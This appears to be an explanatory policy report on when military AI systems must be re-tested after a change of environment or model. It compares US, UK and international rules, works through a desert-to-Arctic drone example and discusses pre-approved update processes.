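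Evaluators could apply SAIL-ON's method to teams by giving some crews an AI tool and others none, changing the mission without warning, and comparing each group's results before and after. A more recent DASH experiment had some of these elements. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes a crew of Space Force and Air Force personnel who worked with AI tools while the rules of engagement changed in real time. The Air Force reports that the tools freed up the crew's attention, but gives no figures for the crew's performance before or after the rules changed.

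## Rules on re-testing military AI for a new environment

Whether a military must re-test an AI system already in service after its mission changes depends on the country, on whether the system counts as a weapon, and on what has changed.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

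Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved.

The rule is less clear when an unmodified weapon is sent to a new environment. The clause on new approvals refers to "modified versions", so a commander could argue that a weapon moved unchanged from a desert to a city does not need new approval. Two other duties partly address this problem. Commanders must use weapons in a way that is consistent with their testing and approval. The service that owns a weapon must also watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing, in coordination with the Pentagon's research chief and its Director of Operational Test and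 Evaluation. A new environment alone can therefore require a new test, but only if someone judges that the difference matters. The duty is stricter when the system itself changes, because the owner must then check that the change has not weakened critical safety features.

The senior approvals do not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. The second exemption would probably cover a Patriot battery, although a new mix of aircraft and missiles made the Patriot's automatic mode far more dangerous in 2003. The battery would still need testing. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approvals in urgent cases, but the waiver clause does not mention the separate section on testing.

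The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or software that is not part of a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that it is unclear whether the directive would cover AI agents that propose courses of action. The directive may therefore not govern some software that helps choose targets.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 text within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The update was still pending in July, and no new version appears to have become public by early December.

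### British rules on dependable AI

Britain's rules cover many more systems. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to image recognition, planning aids and personnel software as well as weapons. Staff must define a system's operational design domain and show that the system performs acceptably across it, including at its edges. They must also show that the system behaves safely when inputs fall outside the domain, and monitor the system's surroundings while it is in use.

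Under these rules, a system moved outside its domain needs new tests even if the software is unchanged, because nobody has shown that it works there. This requirement follows from the duties in JSP 936 taken together, not from any single sentence. When the context of use changes, the organisation must also re-examine how people control the system and who is accountable for it. If the model changes, the organisation has a separate duty to test both old and new behaviour so that it can detect catastrophic forgetting.

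Who must approve a system depends on its remaining ethical risk. The most serious cases go to one of the ministry's top civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers, while individual services and organisations handle minor and moderate ones. Each major organisation now has a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to the UK Defence Journal. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until the right level of management has reviewed it.

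The main weakness of the rules is enforcement. JSP 936 is, according to its cover note, in many ways an "ideal end state", and organisations that cannot yet comply may assess the risk and plan a route to compliance. Compliance is only recommended for older AI that a force repurposes, although forces are most likely to repurpose old systems when the mission changes. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying the rules. The toolkit for the risk assessments is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for AI project teams, so outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the assessments are.

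### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state runs its own reviews and need not publish them. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when a service acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

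Article 36 does not explicitly require another review when an existing weapon moves to a new place. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross extends them to weapons modified after an earlier review. Retraining a target detector could count as a modification, but states have not agreed on how large a change must be to require a new review.

A lawyer may approve a weapon partly because tests showed that its detector can distinguish soldiers from civilians, but those tests were run under particular conditions. If the approval names those conditions, a commander can see when it no longer applies. Whatever the review concluded, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires attackers to take feasible precautions in each attack.

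| | Directive 3000.09 | JSP 936 | Article 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Most defence AI | New weapons, means and methods of warfare |
| New environment, same system | More tests if officials judge them necessary | New evidence if the system leaves its domain | No explicit duty |
| Changed system | Safety tests; new senior approval for some large changes | Tests of old and new behaviour | New review if the change is significant |
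| Who decides | The owning service, test and research officials; senior officials for approvals | Risk owners and managers, according to risk | Each state |

### A desert drone on an Arctic coast

An operational design domain is useful only if a crew can tell whether they are operating inside it. A crew can check a limit such as "visibility over 5 kilometres", but "good weather" is too vague. The domain also needs performance targets, because a detector that works well enough to cue an analyst may not work well enough for other uses.

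Suppose a British unit has an unarmed drone for desert patrol. Its approved domain might read: "The drone marks vehicles and people on foot from 1,000 to 3,000 metres, using the colour camera, over sand and gravel, when the sun is at least 10 degrees above the horizon and visibility is over 5 kilometres. It finds at least 85 percent of vehicles, with no more than two false alerts per flying hour." In January the unit moves to an Arctic coast.

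| Condition | Desert | Arctic coast | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | High sun | Polar night, then weeks of low sun | Detection at each light level |
| Surface | Sand and gravel | Snow, sea ice, rock, open water | Detection and false alarms on each surface |
| Weather | Clear, some dust | Fog, blowing snow, ice on the lens | Detection at the visibility limit; response to a blocked lens |
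| Sensor | Colour camera | Thermal camera in the dark | All detection and calibration tests |
| Objects | Pickup trucks, motorcycles, people | Snowmobiles, small boats, people in white clothing | Recall for each class, with new labels |
| Frequency | A vehicle every few minutes | A vehicle every few hours | Precision and the alert threshold |
| Navigation and links | Mostly reliable | Jamming, weak satellite coverage | Behaviour when the position or link is lost |

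The unit does not need to repeat tests of data encryption or the layout of the operator's screen. If the developer retrains the model on Arctic images and the drone may return to the desert, the unit has to repeat the desert tests too.

Testing every combination of three light levels, four surfaces, three kinds of weather and two cameras would take a long time, because the 72 combinations require 7,200 labelled objects at 100 each. A well-chosen set of 12 combinations includes every pair of settings at least once and needs only 1,200 objects. It can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as fog over sea ice seen through the thermal camera. With 100 objects, the measured recall for one combination is also only accurate to within about 8 percentage points.

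Until the tests are complete, the crew can fly the drone, watch its video and record footage for training and testing. The commander should turn off the automatic alerts for everyone except the test team. Nobody should treat a lack of alerts as evidence that the coast is empty, or pass the software's detections to another unit as confirmed. JSP 936 doesn't list these limits, so the unit would have to write them into its own operating instructions. Approval should come in stages, because tests in February don't show how well the software will work in July, when the sun never sets and the snow has melted.

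Directive 3000.09 would not require an American unit to re-test the same drone before sending it north, because the drone is unarmed. If the unit added a missile and an operator chose every target, the drone would become a semi-autonomous weapon, which would need testing but not the senior approvals.

### The National Academies study

*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies report for the US Air Force, examined how much testing is enough. The Air Force has tested aircraft by established methods for 70 years, but the committee found that these methods do not carry over directly to software that learns from data and gives probabilistic answers. It called for AI-specific test policies and procedures as soon as possible.

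The committee set no universal standard for how much testing is enough. The right amount depends on urgency, risk, scale and how predictable the system has to be, and the people who will use the system should help decide it. They will compare its performance with what they had without AI. The committee said caution should guide the Air Force but not unduly constrain it, which is consistent with both sides' positions in the later dispute.

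What needs testing also depends on how people use the software. The committee distinguished between a single component, such as a target detector, a complete system, such as Maven, and a human-machine team, in which neither the human nor the machine can do the task alone. Evaluators can score a detector on stored images from a new theatre, but to test a human-machine team they also need a crew, because a new setting may change how people interpret the machine's output.

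The Air Force had not yet acquired any modern AI through its standard process for major programmes, except possibly in secret ones. Its AI came from research, demonstrations and upgrades to existing systems. Of its 80 AI projects in April 2021, 74 had research funding and only six had procurement funding. Test rules tied to the purchase of a major new system may therefore miss AI that is added through a software upgrade.

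### A smaller test office and faster deadlines

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office roughly in half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He wrote that the office had redundant functions that the law did not require. The armed services run most operational tests themselves, so the cut does not prove that AI systems now get less testing. But under Directive 3000.09 the office directs testing after changes to a weapon and helps decide when a new environment calls for more. With half the staff, it must examine fewer such cases or spend less time on each.

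The Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy* followed in January 2026. It requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not in statute. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so the board may be able to waive its testing rules, though Kane and Chaudhry do not report that it has done so.

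The strategy set July 2026 as the deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. The department missed it and, as of mid-August, had said nothing about the projects' status. It is unclear how often the department has met the 30-day target for new models.

The June memorandum continued in the same direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". Kane and Chaudhry object that it names no office responsible for making sure that AI is reliable, and provides no money for the work. The first objection is slightly overstated, because the memorandum orders the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of War (the defence secretary's new title), acting through the director of the National Security Agency, to submit standard AI testing methods within 120 days, by 3 October. But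 it does not say who must test each model before use, and a proposed AI test range depends on future funding. The methods may remain secret, so the public may never learn whether officials met the deadline.

The White House also defines robustness as including performance outside a system's intended operating conditions. An evaluator can measure that performance only by testing the system outside those conditions. The White House tells agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system that forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. This should stop a supplier from silently replacing a tested model with an untested one.

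### The dispute over speed and testing

Supporters of faster approval can argue that keeping the old model is also a risk. If Russian forces repaint their trucks and the old detector misses most of them, every week of review prolongs the danger to soldiers. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment, while the makers of Russia's Lancet attack drone respond to operators' complaints within weeks. Ruzic also argues that laboratory tests are a poor guide to combat because they cannot reproduce the enemy's countermeasures. If approval waits for complete evidence, the conditions tested may no longer exist by the time it is granted.

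Pentagon leaders have made a similar case for weapons that shoot down drones. When Hegseth issued a directive to speed up this work in October, a spokesperson said the responsible task force would not put up with slow bureaucracy while the threat was moving quickly (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) covered a further memo that aims to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding such weapons.

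The case for testing first is that an update can do more harm than the problem it was meant to solve. Retraining can erase old skills, and wrong labels can introduce new mistakes. A faulty update may also make every drone that installs it fail in the same way at once, while an enemy's new paint usually spreads gradually. Brown and colleagues warn that weak evaluation leads to expensive redesigns and loses developers the trust of operators, who need to know the conditions under which a model has passed its tests. Kane and Chaudhry add that troops will bypass a system they do not trust, so skipping tests can slow adoption.

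Part of the disagreement is about how badly the old model is doing. Let its recall be a, the recall of a good update b, and that of a faulty one c. If q is the chance that an untested update is faulty, installing it at once gives higher expected recall than keeping the old model when

q < (b − a) / (b − c)

Suppose a good update finds 80 percent of targets and a faulty one finds none. If the old model finds 40 percent, an untested update finds more targets on average as long as its chance of being faulty is below 50 percent. If the old model still finds 75 percent, that chance has to be below about 6 percent. This comparison counts only missed targets and leaves out civilians who die because a faulty model marks them as soldiers, so it suits a search aid much better than a weapon.

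The other part is about how long tests take. In the earlier example of an enemy that changes its disguise every six weeks, a developer who retrained in one day kept average recall at 79 percent. One day of tests lowered this to 78 percent, but a 30-day approval lowered it to about 50 percent. Ruzic's figure of five to ten years covers the development of whole programmes, so it is weak evidence against a test that takes a day and better evidence against sending every update through the process designed for a new weapon.

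Ruzic concedes that the Russian approach sacrifices reliability and has minimal ethical oversight, and does not propose abolishing review. Ruzic proposes, among other measures, rapid prototyping with ethical checks and controlled battlefield trials with allies. Such trials can show how a system performs against real countermeasures, though a trial in Ukraine would not qualify a system for the Arctic.

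### Approving an update process in advance

Officials could approve a plan for updating a military AI system instead of approving each update separately. The US Food and Drug Administration already does this for medical AI. A manufacturer submits a plan describing which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

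A military version for a truck detector might work like this:

1. Officials approve the operational design domain, the kinds of change allowed and the minimum scores.
2. An independent evaluator keeps a secret test set for each approved condition, such as snow, dusk or trucks under nets.
3. The developer retrains the model, and a program automatically runs it on every set. These are regression tests, which check that an update has not damaged what worked before.
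4. The evaluator also tests the update on fresh images of the change that prompted it.
5. If the model passes, a few units use it first, with the old version ready to reinstall.
6. If it fails, or the change falls outside the plan, a person decides what to do.

Existing rules could allow one approval to cover a tested series of updates. JSP 936 requires regression testing after an update. Directive 3000.09 requires developers to show before fielding that they can reprogram a system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. It also requires new senior approval only for versions outside the scope of the earlier approval, so officials could define that scope to include the series. The scope would have to be narrow, because approval for "all ground vehicles in all climates" would remove the check.

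Automatic tests need careful thresholds. Suppose the program checks 20 conditions and each check has a 5 percent chance of failing a harmless update. If the checks are independent, 64 percent of harmless updates will fail at least one. Cutting the chance to 0.25 percent per check reduces this to about 5 percent, but the checks then miss more real damage. With 400 objects per condition, the stricter check would catch a fall in recall from 80 to 75 percent about 40 percent of the time, compared with nearly 80 percent for the looser one. A better procedure is to keep the looser check and use a second set of images to retest any condition that fails, which takes more labelled data but little extra time.

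A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who sees the score after every attempt can gradually fit the model to the set without ever seeing its images. The evaluator should therefore report only a pass or a fail where possible, and replace part of each set regularly. Brown and colleagues also advise evaluators to revise their test data as their understanding of the threat changes. Updating the sets takes staff, and the Pentagon's central test office now has fewer than it used to.

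Pre-approval works best for frequent, limited changes, such as new paint on a familiar truck. It would not cover the drone's move to the Arctic. Even a perfect result on every desert test would not show whether the system works there, because none of the test images contain sea ice.
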